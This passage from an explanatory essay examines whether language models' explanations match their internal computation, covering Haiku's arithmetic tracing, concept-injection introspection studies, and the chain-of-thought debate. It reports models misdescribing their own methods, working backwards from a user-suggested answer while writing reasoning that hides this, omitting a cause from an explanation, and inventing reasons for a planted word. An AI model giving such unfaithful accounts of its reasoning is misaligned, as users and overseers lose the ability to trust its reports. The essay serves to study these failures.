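When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, its explanation was that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, as children learn to do at school. This is partly right, because the model did combine the 6 and the 9. But the explanation leaves out the rough estimate and instead cites carrying, which did not produce the answer.

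The researchers had causal evidence that the last-digit feature does arithmetic. It was also active when Haiku predicted the year of a journal's volume 36, apparently by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

Haiku gave its one-word answer before it explained itself, so the explanation could not have affected the sum. "How did you get that?" can also be a request for a method that justifies the answer. Still, a false explanation is unsurprising in this example. A model learns to add by predicting the results of sums and learns to explain addition from explanations that people have written, and nothing in that training requires its explanation to match how it adds.

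The researchers also found a case where reasoning written before an answer misstated where a number came from. They asked Haiku to work out the cosine of 23423 and multiply it by 5, and told it that someone had calculated the result as 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, but tracing showed that it had worked backwards, dividing the suggested 4 by 5. When the researchers suppressed the features for "4" or for dividing by 5, the model became less likely to write 0.8. The model could still have used 0.8 to reach its final answer.

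On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the traced computation matched what Haiku wrote. These were a few chosen examples, and the tracing captures only part of a model's activity, so they do not show how often Haiku's explanations are false.

### Is there a "computational split brain"?

Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, describes models that can explain a procedure but fail to carry it out, and calls this "computational split-brain syndrome". For example, Claude Sonnet 4 could correctly explain how to compare decimals but answered that 9.11 was larger than 9.9. Zhang argues that models explain and calculate through separate pathways that their training gives them no way to connect.

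The main evidence comes from a test in which Zhang gave LLaMA2-7B-chat 250 arithmetic problems in three forms: instructions for solving the problem, an equation with its result, and a short story with the same result. The model's vectors for the instructions were far from those for the equations and stories, which were closer to each other.

This is weak evidence for separate pathways. The texts differ in wording, and the equations and stories both state a result, so a model that represents what it reads should separate them. Kisako and colleagues' evidence had the same weakness. The vectors also came from the model reading finished texts, not from it explaining or calculating anything.

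Zhang's other evidence has similar problems. As LLaMA2-7B did sums, its activity became more like the final layer's with each layer, which Zhang interprets as a sign that the model was assembling stored patterns instead of following an algorithm. But each layer adds its output to what the earlier layers produced, so the activity is likely to move somewhat closer to its final state whatever the model is computing. Zhang also places multiplication outside TC0, a class of problems that includes everything a transformer can solve in one pass, although computer scientists have known for decades that multiplying whole numbers lies inside it.

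The name suggests a disconnection like the one that surgery caused in P.S. To justify it, experimenters would need one intervention that stops a model from explaining multiplication without impairing its arithmetic, and another that does the reverse. Without both, the gap could easily be a resource artefact, meaning that one task is just harder than the other. A model can give the same textbook explanation for every pair of decimals, but it has to work out each comparison separately.

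One of Zhang's own observations counts against a disconnection. When Claude Sonnet 4 explained the method using 9.9 and 9.11 as its example, it compared them correctly. Writing out the method seems to have helped the model apply it.

Haiku added correctly but misdescribed how it did so. It still gave a good account of school addition. Because both models could explain that method, the two cases do not form a double dissociation.

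### Asking about a planted concept

Experimenters can also plant something in a model's activity and ask the model what it notices, so they know in advance what a correct report would be. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) used the same kind of concept vectors as Gurnee and colleagues, adding the vector for a word such as "bread" to a model's activity while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought.

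A model could say "bread" just because the injection made that word more likely. Lindsey therefore looked for replies in which the model first said it had noticed something and then named the concept. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 did this and named the right concept in about 20% of trials. When Lindsey injected nothing, the standard Claude models raised no false alarms in 100 trials, which suggests a true false-alarm rate below about 3%. Injections also did not make the model more likely to say yes to unrelated questions.

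In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected a representation of "bread" into the model's internal activity before that word, the model was more likely to claim that it had meant to say it. Its claim therefore depended on its internal state, but it made up the reason it gave, much as people did in the choice-blindness experiment.

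In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the detection test with 821 concepts on two large open models. The rates below come from the best layer for each measure and exclude incoherent replies.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Detected an injection | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the right concept | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

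Of the wrong concepts Qwen named, 74.8% were "apple". Correct names also tended to appear later in its replies than wrong ones. When the researchers stopped the injection before the reply began, Qwen detected it about as often, but at later layers it mentioned the right concept much less. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened but cannot identify it. Continued injection may push them towards the right word.

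This is a single dissociation, and naming one concept out of hundreds is harder than saying yes. But the wrong guesses are evidence against difficulty alone explaining the gap. If Qwen had a faint record of "ocean", it should wrongly guess a related word like "river" more often than an unrelated one like "apple", and its guesses showed no such pattern.

It is less clear how much of the detection is genuine. With injections at one layer and strength where Qwen did well, it also said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It detected its own injections more often than that, but at many other layers it was just as likely to say yes when asked about a different model. Some of the 53.9% may therefore occur because injection makes the model more willing to accept strange suggestions. The absence of false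 alarms does not rule this out, because the trials that tested for them had no injection.

### Accurate perception with an unfaithful explanation

An unfaithful explanation is not evidence that a model misperceived its input. Haiku had clearly registered both numbers, or it could not have added them. A model can describe its input well but badly explain what caused its answer, because these are different tasks.

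In the X-ray example, suppose the lead of "yes" over "no" starts at −2, the scan adds 1, and the radiologist's note adds 3. The lead is then 2, so the model answers yes. Its explanation describes the nodule accurately and gives it as the reason for the answer, but leaves out the note. Without the note, the lead would have been −1 and the answer would have been no.

*When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) cites several studies with similar results, including one in which models scored high on perception but low on faithfulness. It also notes that these tests use questions with correct answers, which makes it hard to tell unfaithful reasoning from difficulty with the question.

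An unfaithful explanation may still be based on what the model perceived. The description of the nodule, for example, may have come directly from the scan.

### Should anyone call it reasoning?

Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI researcher at Arizona State University, thinks the name "chain of thought" is misleading. He told Quanta Magazine that chains of thought are more like "mumblings", which help a model retrieve a plausible solution much as muttering can jog a person's memory. His group found that replacing correct reasoning text with wrong or irrelevant text did not reduce a model's performance on a formal reasoning task. In a 2024 study at New York University, strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought.

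Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees, saying that critics relied on quirks of models that are now obsolete and that the company's model reasons "like a human would". In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, and Bubeck points to its published chain of thought. But the published version is a rewritten summary, so outsiders cannot use it to check which steps the model wrote or which ones it needed to reach the solution.

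In theory, written steps should help because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can do in a row before it produces a token. Once it has written an intermediate result, it can start the next operation from there. Zhang cites a proof that transformers can solve more kinds of problem with enough intermediate steps than without them. Dots allow a model to do more computation, but they cannot record a result such as 391 for it to use later.

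Experiments support this for some tasks. Fu and colleagues found that randomising DeepSeek-R1's written steps made it get many multiplications wrong, and writing out steps partly protected Sonnet 4.5's arithmetic when its J-space was ablated. Kambhampati's results show that the words need not mean what they seem to mean in every task, but not that the words are irrelevant in these tasks.

Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, accepts both sides' main findings. She says that the method works, that the text may not match what happens inside the model, and that much of the text can be removed. If changing a number in the text changes the answer accordingly, "reasoning" seems a fair description of what the text contributes. But the text may still misstate where that number came from, as Haiku's text did with 0.8.
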